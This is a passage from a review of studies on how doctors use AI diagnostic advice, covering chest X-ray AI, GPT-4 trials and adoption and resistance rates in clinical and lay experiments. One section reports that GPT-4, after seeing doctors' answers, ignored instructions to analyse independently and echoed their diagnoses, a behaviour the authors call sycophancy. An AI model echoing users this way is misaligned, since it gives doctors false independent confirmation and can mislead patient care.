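The claim that the AI outperformed most of these doctors depends on whether the five specialists or the participants' consensus sets the correct answer. The specialists are probably the better guide, because each had at least ten years of experience, while a consensus of participants will tend to favour those who share the group's habits. If the consensus is the better guide, the AI was an ordinary reader and there was less reason to defer to it. The claim also depends on the finding. The AI did better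 than most participants on each of the two main findings, but it beat only 42% of them at spotting fluid in the lungs and 43% at spotting a collapsed lung.

The lack of benefit is a more robust finding than the AI's ranking. The researchers repeated the analysis with five other versions of the standard, including one that kept only the cases where the specialists' view was clear. The AI's effect on the average error ranged from a small reduction of 0.6 points to an increase of 1.9 points.

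CheXpert is also old. It works from images shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels, and the participants saw only its probabilities, not where on the X-ray a finding was. Agarwal and colleagues reply that it resembles the commercial products that followed it. A more accurate program would offer a larger potential gain, and radiologists might give it more weight. But any program that reads the same X-ray as the radiologist will use some of the same evidence, and there is no obvious reason why a more accurate one would lead radiologists to account for that overlap.

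The participants had only fifty examples and a video to prepare them for the new tool, but about 60% had used AI tools for radiology before, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought this one was inaccurate. The Vietnamese radiologists used it in four sessions over at least six weeks, and its effect on their accuracy did not noticeably change between sessions, so that amount of practice alone didn't seem to help. The researchers leave open whether proper training would.

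The experiment also did not involve live patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI for blood clots in the lungs during real clinical work, and found that their patterns of agreement with it changed over time. An experiment lasting a few sessions could miss such a slow change.

The weights may be unreliable because the researchers' preregistered analysis plan did not cover how they would estimate and compare the models of updating. Researchers who are free to choose among models after seeing the data may settle on one that fits by chance. Kovach and colleagues note that in the first version of the paper, the preferred model beat 11 others.

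This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the same model came out best in two other analyses. It fit best again when Agarwal and colleagues included all the findings for which the AI gave a probability, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 1.07. A different statistical method also selected it and gave the original weights of 0.26 and 0.88.

The rival models are much less stable, which matters for how the blame is divided between the two mistakes. In the model that allows for overlap across all findings, *b* was 0.53 in the main analysis but −0.01 with the other statistical method. When the researchers adjusted radiologists' percentages to match how often the findings were present, *b* rose to 1.10 and *d* was 0.89, which would amount to automation bias.

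The estimate that neglect removes less than a third of the benefit depends on the figure of 0.53. If the true value were near zero, radiologists would be ignoring everything the AI could add to their own reading, and neglect alone would eliminate the benefit. But neglect still would not explain why they did *worse* in the middle of the AI's range. The evidence for a second mistake is therefore stronger than any estimate of how much harm each mistake does.

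### A similar result with lay people

An experiment by Kovach and colleagues is a partial check on these results. Lay people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, which requires no medical training. Because the question has a true answer, the result does not depend on a panel's opinion.

Using a version of the same equation, the researchers estimated that participants gave a weight of 0.51 to the AI's recommendation and 0.78 to their own first judgement. This is also automation neglect, though milder than among the radiologists. The estimate assumes that participants ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and simpler rules described their behaviour better than the equation did. The exact weights are therefore less certain than the general finding that people gave the AI too little weight.

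Participants were right 61.8% of the time before they saw the AI's recommendation and 66.2% afterwards, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Unlike the radiologists, they improved, but by less than a third of what they would have gained by following the AI every time. Even with its help, 91% of them were less accurate than the AI.

The difference may be partly because the lay people had more to gain. The AI was more accurate than 98% of them were unaided, so moving towards its advice was usually a good idea, even if they did it clumsily. The radiologists were much closer to their AI in skill, and had more to lose by moving towards its advice in the wrong cases.

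Participants left 78.6% of their answers exactly as they were, and 32 of the 377 never changed one. They often had no need to change their answer, because the AI agreed with their first judgement about 62% of the time. But even if they kept every answer the AI agreed with, they must also have kept their original answer, to the exact percentage point, in at least two out of five cases where it disagreed.

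## Trials in which a language model outscored the doctors using it

Researchers estimated how much weight doctors put on the chest X-ray AI's advice, but they cannot easily do the same for a language model, because it gives its advice in prose. Instead, they usually compare the total scores of doctors with the model, doctors without it and sometimes the model alone.

Later work often returns to *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model then available through the paid version of ChatGPT. Doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old, but researchers still disagree about why doctors who could consult it scored so much lower than the model alone.

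### Fifty doctors, six cases and one hour

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues recruited 50 US doctors, most of them in internal medicine. About half were residents, who are still training in their specialty. The researchers randomly assigned 25 doctors to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. The other 25 had only their usual resources.

Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, with instructions to put quality before speed. The vignettes described real patients and came from a set that researchers had used in the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers. The trial's researchers also replaced phrases that would give a diagnosis away, describing "livedo reticularis", for example, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

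Doctors filled in a worksheet for each case. They listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the whole worksheet, so GPT-4's score of 92% doesn't mean that it diagnosed 92% of the patients correctly.

After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better-graded final diagnosis (interval 0.7 to 2.8). Both intervals include no effect as well as worse performance with GPT-4.

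The score for GPT-4 alone comes from a secondary analysis. A researcher gave the model each vignette three times, using a prompt the team had refined, and did not edit the replies. The median score across the 18 replies was 92%. This was 16 points higher than the score of doctors working without GPT-4, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points, so the true advantage could be small or very large.

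That interval is also for a different comparison from the one relevant to neglect, which is between GPT-4 and the doctors who could use it. GPT-4's median score was 92% and those doctors' was 76%, but Goh and colleagues give no interval for the difference.

Still, the doctors with GPT-4 probably missed much of what it could have offered. If the model's true advantage was 16 points, even the top of the interval for the doctors' gain, 8 points, would be only half of it. Siden, Kerman and colleagues, whose analysis of the doctors' chats is discussed below, cite an earlier study by McDuff and colleagues in which a language model alone also outscored doctors using it.

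However, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not measure why GPT-4's advantage disappeared when doctors used it.

### A second trial, with no visible gap

The same group found a different result when they asked doctors what to do for a patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors up to five vignettes about management (decisions on treatment, testing and follow-up). One patient was a 72-year-old who developed an irregular heart rhythm after gallbladder surgery. Doctors received the information in stages and could not change earlier answers.

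Such cases often have no single right answer, so expert panels listed many points that deserved credit. Few people would think of all of them, so a score of 40% is not a failing grade. Doctors scored 35.7% on average without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors using it.

This near tie is weak evidence that the doctors weighed the advice well. The interval for the difference between GPT-4 and its users runs from about −7 to 9 points, so the true gap could be as large as the whole benefit of having the model. The doctors also had less to gain from GPT-4 here, since it beat the unaided doctors by about 7 points rather than 16.

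However, on the questions in the management trial that asked for a diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than doctors without it (interval 3 to 21). So doctors with little training in using the model could get diagnostic help from it, at least in some settings. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the two trials' results may have differed because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors interacted with the model. Because the trials differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

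### Did doctors reject good answers?

The explanation closest to automation neglect is that doctors in the diagnosis trial discounted good answers from GPT-4. The Lifespan Research Institute reports that they often dismissed valid suggestions, but Goh and colleagues' paper gives no count of such dismissals. The paper attributes the gap to how heavily a model's output depends on the wording of the prompt.

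Doctors in the GPT-4 group did not have to record an answer before consulting the model, so their scores alone could not show whether they had dismissed its advice. Studies that record a doctor's answer before and after the advice test this much more directly.

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available evidence on what happened inside the trial. It reports interviews with 22 doctors who had worked through three vignettes with GPT-4. One doctor asked only specific questions to avoid having "a computer give me a diagnosis initially". Another summarised the case by hand to avoid "outsourcing all of my thinking". These doctors wanted to think for themselves first, which differs from rejecting a correct answer after seeing it. But a doctor who thinks first may never ask the question that would have produced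 that answer.

### Did doctors ask questions that were too narrow?

Stanford Medicine's *AI in Medicine* reports that many doctors in the diagnosis trial treated GPT-4 more like a search engine. Suppose a patient has a lacy rash, kidney failure and a recent heart procedure. A doctor who asks only what causes a lacy rash gets a general list of causes instead of an analysis of the case. She could believe the whole list and still score far below GPT-4 working from the full case.

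Siden and colleagues tested this idea with the chat logs from both trials. They sorted each case by how much of the vignette the doctor had typed or pasted in:

- **Copy-pasters** gave GPT-4 the entire vignette.
- **Selective copy-pasters** gave it the sections they thought relevant.
- **Summarizers** described the case in their own words.
- **Searchers** typed short queries of no more than a sentence.

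The logs covered 95 diagnosis cases from 22 doctors and 158 management cases from 42 doctors. Copy-pasting and searching were the most common approaches. No approach led to higher scores than the others, although Siden and colleagues had expected doctors to score higher when they gave GPT-4 more of the case.

Copy-pasters did not score well above searchers, which is the strongest evidence against narrow questions as the main cause of the gap. Copy-pasters gave GPT-4 the same facts that the researchers gave it, so they should have scored well above searchers if seeing its response to the full case were enough.

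But the doctors chose how to use GPT-4, and their choice may have depended on the case. A doctor who is baffled has good reason to paste in everything, while one who already knows the diagnosis may only need to look up a test. Copy-pasters could therefore have gained a lot from GPT-4 and still scored no higher than searchers, if they were less sure of the diagnosis to begin with.

Siden and colleagues also did not check the accuracy of GPT-4's replies, so they could not distinguish doctors who received the right diagnosis and left it out from doctors who received a poor reply. Identifying neglect would require comparing what the model suggested with what the doctor wrote down.

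The logs rule out the explanation that doctors didn't use the chatbot. In two of the six diagnosis cases, every doctor with a usable log consulted it, and in each of the other four, only one or two did not. Doctors also don't always use a chatbot like a search engine. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), a separate trial about a patient with chest pain, many doctors pasted the vignette or the question straight into the chat.

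### Did the researchers have a better prompt?

Even a doctor who pasted in the whole case may have worded her request badly. Goh and colleagues developed their prompt over several attempts, following published advice on how to give a model context and instructions. The doctors received no training in writing prompts. Goh and colleagues suggest that hospitals could train doctors to write better prompts or build good prompts into their software.

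The chat logs are not enough to determine how much this mattered. Siden and colleagues also tried to classify the doctors' prompting styles, but doctors often mixed several styles in one case, and it was often unclear whether they were instructing the model at all.

The management trial is some evidence that the prompt doesn't fully explain why the model outscored doctors in diagnosis. The researchers refined their prompt in that trial too, and the doctors scored about as well as the model with only basic instruction in using GPT-4. An expert-written prompt may still matter more in diagnosis, where the worksheet required a particular set of lists.

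### Did the score reward thorough writing?

The remaining explanation is that some doctors reasoned well but wrote down too little of their reasoning. Stanford HAI's *AI can improve medical diagnostic accuracy* interprets the doctors' lower scores as a sign that they explained their reasoning less fully. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, told the Lifespan Research Institute that doctors who feel confident about a diagnosis probably don't spend time explaining it.

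The marking scheme makes this plausible. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the worksheet and give its total as 19 points. They divide up as follows:

| Part of the worksheet | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings for and against each diagnosis | 12 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Suppose a doctor lists three plausible diagnoses, picks the right one and orders the right tests, but earns only half the points for findings because her notes are brief. She scores 13 out of 19, or 68%. A second doctor picks the wrong final diagnosis but fills in everything else perfectly, and he scores 17 out of 19, or 89%, even though most patients would prefer the first doctor.

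A language model can write the findings for all twelve points in seconds, whereas the doctors using GPT-4 typically spent less than nine minutes on a case. The model may therefore have scored 92% to the doctors' 76% partly because it wrote more.

The management trial used a different rubric, but longer answers scored higher there too, by roughly 0.3 points per 100 characters. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of having GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. This adjustment may understate the benefit, since an answer can be longer because GPT-4 contributed a good idea. The trial also didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so adding another suggestion could raise a doctor's score but not lower it.

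The four explanations could all be true at once, and the 2024 data can't show how much of the gap each one accounts for. A better test would be to give doctors a complete answer from a well-prompted model and record whether they use it.

### Showing doctors the full answer

Everett and colleagues came close to that test. They ran their trial in the winter of 2024–25 with 70 doctors, using the vignettes and scoring system from the 2024 trial. They gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions that made it follow a fixed procedure with each doctor. Before starting, every doctor watched a live demonstration of how to paste the whole vignette into GPT-4.

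In one group, 27 doctors read GPT-4's analysis, which listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered first and then pasted their answers into GPT-4 with the vignette. GPT-4 gave its own analysis and a table showing where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, with criticism of each diagnosis. The doctors then kept or revised their answers.

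The table lists the results alongside those of the two earlier trials. The management scores come from a different rubric, so they are comparable only within their row.

| Trial | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues' management trial (means) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis (means) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

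Everett and colleagues also give a median of 89.5% for GPT-4 alone, which is the fairer figure to set against the 92% from 2024.

The 75% is the AI-second doctors' score on their own first answers, before they saw GPT-4's analysis, not the score of a separate control group. Their rise to 82% may therefore come partly from looking at each case twice, which could have helped even without AI. They also knew that help was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers, although 75% is close to what unaided doctors scored in 2024. The AI-first group never answered unaided, so its 9.9-point advantage comes from comparing different doctors.

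The 87% figure is more informative than the 92% from 2024 because it comes from the AI-first group's own chats. Everett and colleagues scored 30 of the analyses that GPT-4 gave those doctors before they answered. Narrow questions and clumsy prompts therefore cannot explain any difference between the AI and the doctors in that group. The difference was about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

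This is evidence against the idea that doctors reject good advice from a language model. The AI-first doctors read the model's complete analysis and scored nearly as well as it did. If they had dismissed most of it, their scores would probably have stayed much closer to 75%.

Copying might explain some of this success, since GPT-4 listed findings for and against each diagnosis in much the form that the graders rewarded. But it can't explain all of it. Everett and colleagues separately scored the "clinically actionable" decisions, the final diagnosis and the next steps, which make up 4 of the 19 points and matter most to patients. In the AI-second group, scores on these decisions rose by 14.9 percentage points after doctors saw the analysis. That is about 0.6 points per case, nearly half of the total gain of about 1.3.

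### Signs of discounting in the second-opinion group

Doctors may have taken more from the AI when they saw its analysis before answering. Those who did scored 8.9 points higher on actionable decisions than those who answered first (interval 1.1 to 16). Across the whole worksheet, the difference was only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

A doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may be slow to give it up, which would be a form of neglect. But none of the doctors ignored the AI completely. Even the 14 in the AI-second group who typed only the required text all changed something in their answers after reading its analysis.

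Another possible reason for the AI-second group's lower score is that GPT-4 gave it worse advice. The model had seen those doctors' answers before it wrote its own analysis, and it did not always follow its instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

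Such an echo creates the same overlap problem that misled the radiologists. Suppose a doctor tells the AI she suspects a blood clot, and it lists a blood clot partly because she mentioned it. If she treats its agreement as independent confirmation, she counts her own opinion twice. She would do better to discount that agreement heavily, but an observer who assumed the AI's answer was independent of hers would mistake this for neglect.

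Everett and colleagues scored GPT-4's own answers only in the AI-first group, so their results don't show how far the doctors in the AI-second group fell short of the advice they received.

Some of the doctors' caution was also justified. After doctors in the AI-second group saw the analysis, their scores on actionable decisions rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%. Most of the falls were a single point. In one AI-first case, GPT-4's output said the patient had a fever, but the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold. The doctor objected, and GPT-4's reply accepted the correction.

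Everett and colleagues credit the structured exchange for the better results, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well as it had in the 2024 trial. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to one trial or the other. About 39% of the later group used AI at least weekly, compared with 16% of the doctors in the 2024 trial. The later group also watched a demonstration and had to consult the model on every case. Any of these differences could have improved the results. Researchers have since tried several other ways to redesign the exchange.

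### What the pooled studies add

Language models help doctors a little on average, according to analyses that combine many trials. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 doctors, found that assistance improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a doctor from the 50th percentile of unaided doctors to about the 58th.

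*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter inclusion criteria, and its estimates are far less certain. Only two eligible studies measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Together they suggested that doctors were 1.59 times as likely to be right with a model, but the interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether using one helped or hurt their accuracy.

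Two studies that used combined scores for diagnosis and management gave a clearer average gain of 4.9 points (interval 0.7 to 9.1). But Wang and colleagues estimated that the result of a new study would probably fall between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41, so the average does little to help a hospital predict how its own doctors' scores would change.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Doctors who used it to diagnose joint and autoimmune diseases worked faster but were no more accurate.

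Comparing doctors with and without a model can show that AI helps, but not whether they use it as well as they could. That requires a score for the AI alone, which many trials don't report. Wang and colleagues note that in studies that included this score, doctors using the model did not consistently beat the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern well beyond medicine, with people using AI usually doing better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

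### How accurate the AI alone is now

The case for deferring to AI depends on how well it performs without a doctor, and models have improved since GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight newer models on 190 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model wrote opinions as several different specialists, then merged them into a final report. Another language model, calibrated against doctors' ratings, graded the reports from 0 to 3 on eight criteria.

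OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first overall. Its lists of possible diagnoses scored about 2.95 out of 3, but its final conclusions scored only about 1.7. The other models had the same weakness. Across all eight, 81% of reports earned full marks for the list of possible diagnoses, but 63% of the scores for the conclusion were 0 or 1. The grader looked for conclusions that were both definite and no more confident than the evidence allowed.

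Another recent study found almost the opposite. According to Medical Economics, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given complete patient information, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (Cheng, 2026) summarises what appears to be the same study, by Rao and colleagues, which tested 21 models on 29 vignettes.

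The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bokov and colleagues graded the quality of a written conclusion rather than whether the diagnosis was correct. They also used complete published case reports, while the models in Rao and colleagues' study did poorly early in a case, when much was still unknown.

The right weight for an AI's advice can change during a single consultation, which matters for judging neglect. A doctor who largely ignores a model's suggestions when a patient has just arrived may be acting sensibly, but if she gives its answer equally little weight once all the test results are in, she may be disregarding very good advice.

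Neither study shows how far current models outperform doctors. Bokov and colleagues did not have doctors attempt the cases. Their cases were also public, and the models received each article's title, so they may have recalled some answers from their training data.

Evidence from real patients is even scarcer. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, while the rest used simulated cases or exam-style questions. Of those 1,048 studies, 19 were prospective randomised trials.

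## Studies that record a doctor's answer before and after the advice

Researchers can count how often doctors reject good advice by using an advice-taking experiment from psychology, in which the doctor answers a case, sees the AI's answer, and answers again.

Recording people's answers before and after the advice is now the usual way to measure reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their decisions in similar steps.

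### Adoption and resistance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, derived two rates from the design, which in plainer words are:

- **Adoption rate:** among cases where the doctor was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- **Resistance rate:** among cases where the doctor was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

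The ideal is 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach it, because some of an AI's errors look just like its correct answers.

Neither rate includes cases where the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. If both say melanoma and the doctor's final answer is melanoma, she may have relied on the AI or ignored it.

Researchers can badly overestimate doctors' reliance on AI if they count every matching answer as reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors in the comparison group, who never saw the AI's suggestions, gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), because some cases mislead both doctors and AI.

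The two rates also need to be read together. Someone who accepts all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and someone who decides by coin toss whether to accept it scores about 50% on both. When the two rates add up to 100%, the person gives up her answer as often for wrong advice as for right advice, so she isn't distinguishing right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 members of the public to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation switched to its answer in 29.6% of the cases where switching would help (the adoption rate) and kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where switching would hurt (the resistance rate). Schemmer and colleagues took the resistance rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched almost as often when it would hurt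 (28.1%) as when it would help, so they were mostly just reluctant to switch.

### Forty-six doctors and an AI that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin disease. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

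After answering, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model (Llama-4 Scout) to answer from the passages it finds. She judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed her own without being told whether CORA was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of the cases where CORA could correct them (the adoption rate; 95% confidence interval 57 to 71). Where it could mislead them, they kept their right answer in 64.6% of cases (the resistance rate; 51 to 78) and gave it up in the other 35%. Unlike the hotel-review participants, these doctors could therefore partly tell good advice from bad.

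### Why equal rates produce unequal errors

Two nearly identical rates might suggest that the doctors relied too little about as often as they relied too much. The counts show otherwise.

| | Doctor first wrong, AI right | Doctor first right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 171 | 48 |
| Doctor ended right | 110 | 31 |
| Doctor ended wrong | 61 | 17 |
| Failure rate | 36% | 35% |

The doctors missed help 61 times and were misled 17 times. They failed at the same rate in both situations, but the first arose more than three times as often. In general:

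*missed help = cases where the doctor is wrong and the AI right × (1 − adoption rate)*

*times misled = cases where the doctor is right and the AI wrong × (1 − resistance rate)*

In this study, doctors made 61 errors by rejecting correct advice. They started with the right answer and received wrong advice in 48 cases, so even if they had switched to the wrong answer every time, they would have made fewer errors that way than by rejecting correct advice.

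The number of cases of each kind depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI are. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of 1,000 cases before she sees the AI's advice. After she sees it, her final answer is wrong in a third of the cases where the AI could help her and in a third of those where it could mislead her. The table shows what happens as the AI improves, assuming its errors are unrelated to hers.

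| AI accuracy | Chances to be helped | Chances to be misled | Missed help | Times misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 280 | 60 | 93 |
| 70% | 210 | 210 | 70 | 70 |
| 80% | 240 | 140 | 80 | 47 |
| 90% | 270 | 70 | 90 | 23 |
| 95% | 285 | 35 | 95 | 12 |

The doctor behaves the same way in every row, but missed help goes from being less common than the other error to being eight times as common. The two errors are equally common when the AI is 70% accurate, the same as the doctor.

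That tipping point doesn't depend on the assumption that the AI's and the doctor's errors are unrelated. Cases where both are right or both are wrong add equally to the two scores, so the number of cases where the advice could help, minus the number where it could mislead, always equals the AI's right answers minus the doctor's. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the advice could have helped in 171 decisions and misled in 48, a difference of 123. The doctors' first answers were right in 521 decisions, so CORA must have been right in 644, or 87.5%.

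Anyone who uses an AI more accurate than herself, and is as likely to reject its correct advice when she is wrong as to accept its wrong advice when she is right, will therefore miss help more often than she is misled. This difference grows as models become more accurate. With the same search system, GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly.

A doctor who notices that the AI is rarely wrong may also stop checking it. In the 90% row, a doctor who always followed the AI would never reject helpful advice but would be misled 70 times, so being misled would become the more common error. Those 70 errors are still fewer than the 113 in the table.

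### Seventeen or twenty-three?

Chanda and colleagues also report that 23 right answers became wrong after the doctors saw CORA's, a total that includes the 17 above. The other six must come from the 473 decisions in which the doctor's first answer and CORA's were both right. Those six changes may be slips or second thoughts, but wrong advice did not cause them.

The same counts help to show whether the doctors neglected CORA's advice or were just unlucky when they refused it. In the 219 cases where exactly one of the two answers, the doctor's first or CORA's, was right, it was CORA's 78% of the time. A doctor who couldn't tell good advice from bad should have switched every time, which would have produced 171 right answers. The doctors switched in some cases and not in others, and got 141 right. They had some ability to spot wrong advice, but it did not make up for the good advice they refused.

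So they gave CORA less weight than its accuracy warranted. That may still have been reasonable, since they got no feedback during the session and could not have learned how accurate it was.

### What the citations did

The doctors' willingness to switch depended heavily on whether they thought a cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Missed help | Misled |
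|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 | 15 |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 | 2 |

Chanda and colleagues stress the danger in the first row. A passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct, and doctors who accepted such a passage as support abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The contrast with the second row is too large to dismiss, although the sample is small and the interval for the resistance rate runs from 17% to 53%.

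The paper gives less attention to a drawback in the second row. When doctors saw no supporting citation, they were excellent at resisting wrong advice, but they also rejected right advice. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases where either it or the doctors had the right answer, so a missing citation was a good reason to trust it less but not to assume it was wrong. The doctors' scepticism preserved 23 right answers and made them miss 33.

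It is unclear how much the citations caused any of this. The doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor already sure that CORA was wrong may have judged its sources harshly. An experiment that randomly varied the quality of the citations would be needed to find out.

### Other clinicians

Endoscopists failed to take correct AI advice even more often. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet has changed. The AI marked suspicious areas. The table compares their results with those from dermatology.

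| Study | Doctor wrong, AI right | Missed help | Doctor right, AI wrong | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 171 | 61 (36%) | 48 | 17 (35%) |
| Roser and colleagues | 240 | 154 (64%) | 70 | 20 (29%) |

The endoscopists' adoption rate for right advice was only 36%. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice almost as often (29%), so, like the hotel-review participants, they were poor at telling right advice from wrong. The four experts adopted right advice in 16 of 57 cases (28%) and the other endoscopists in 70 of 183 (38%), but that difference is only suggestive because there were so few experts. Both groups resisted wrong advice about equally well.

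Roser and colleagues suggest that the doctors would have got around 16% more of the assessments right if they had always followed the AI's advice. This figure includes the 165 wrong final answers that the AI would have corrected, but doesn't subtract the 55 correct ones that the doctors would have lost. The net gain would have been 110 of 1,034 assessments, or about 11 percentage points, which is still more than the 6 points by which the AI actually improved their accuracy.

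An older experiment with images of suspected melanoma fits the same pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, the average dermatologist was wrong and the AI right on 25 of 94 images, and the dermatologist kept the wrong answer on 14 of them. The dermatologist was right and the AI wrong on only 10 images, so even if the dermatologist had followed the AI's wrong advice on all 10, there would have been fewer of those errors than the 14 made by not following correct advice.

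Ear specialists were much more willing to switch. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 eardrum images with and without an AI that was right on 95 of them. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 79% of the time.

The three professors did so only 66% of the time, and so lost their lead over the senior residents. Without the AI, the professors were right on 79% of images and the residents on 65%. With it, the professors were right on 90% and the residents on 94%.

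These figures isolate the AI's effect less well than the others because the two readings were three months apart, so a clinician could have changed her mind for unrelated reasons. Of the 46 answers that went from right to wrong, 33 had originally matched the AI's. The test also used only images on which two specialists had independently agreed, which may have made the AI look better than it would in a clinic.

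Incorrect advice sometimes lowers doctors' accuracy more than correct advice raises it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice. Their overall accuracy still rose slightly, but only because correct advice was more common.

### Trivia teams and used cars

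Missing correct help was also the more common error in two recent experiments outside medicine. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of experienced trivia players who agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams failed to take correct help 3.9% of the time and abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. The paper is unclear about what these are percentages of, and its adoption rate of 94.4% implies that teams missed correct help somewhat more often than 3.9% of the time. Either way, the teams used their AIs far better than the doctors did.

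Teams did much worse when the AIs disagreed with each other. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. A doctor who consults two programs could make the same mistake.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. The AI judged each car from its photographs and specifications and was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and followed wrong advice in about 15%.

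The result reverses when errors are measured as a share of each kind of advice. Participants overrode 28% of the correct advice but followed 61% of the wrong advice. Wrong advice still caused fewer errors in total because participants received it only a third as often as correct advice. Mishra and colleagues did not record a first answer, so these percentages include cases where the participant would have agreed with the AI anyway and are not adoption and resistance rates.

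People can also lean toward accepting AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), another experiment outside medicine, participants tended to have high adoption rates and low resistance rates. Whether such people are misled by wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice depends on how accurate their AI is.

### Does answering first make doctors stubborn?

Doctors may defend a diagnosis because they have already written it down, so the design may produce some of the reluctance it measures. Changing an answer may also take more effort than keeping it, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Either effect would lower the adoption rate and raise the resistance rate, making missed help look more common than it is in clinics where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

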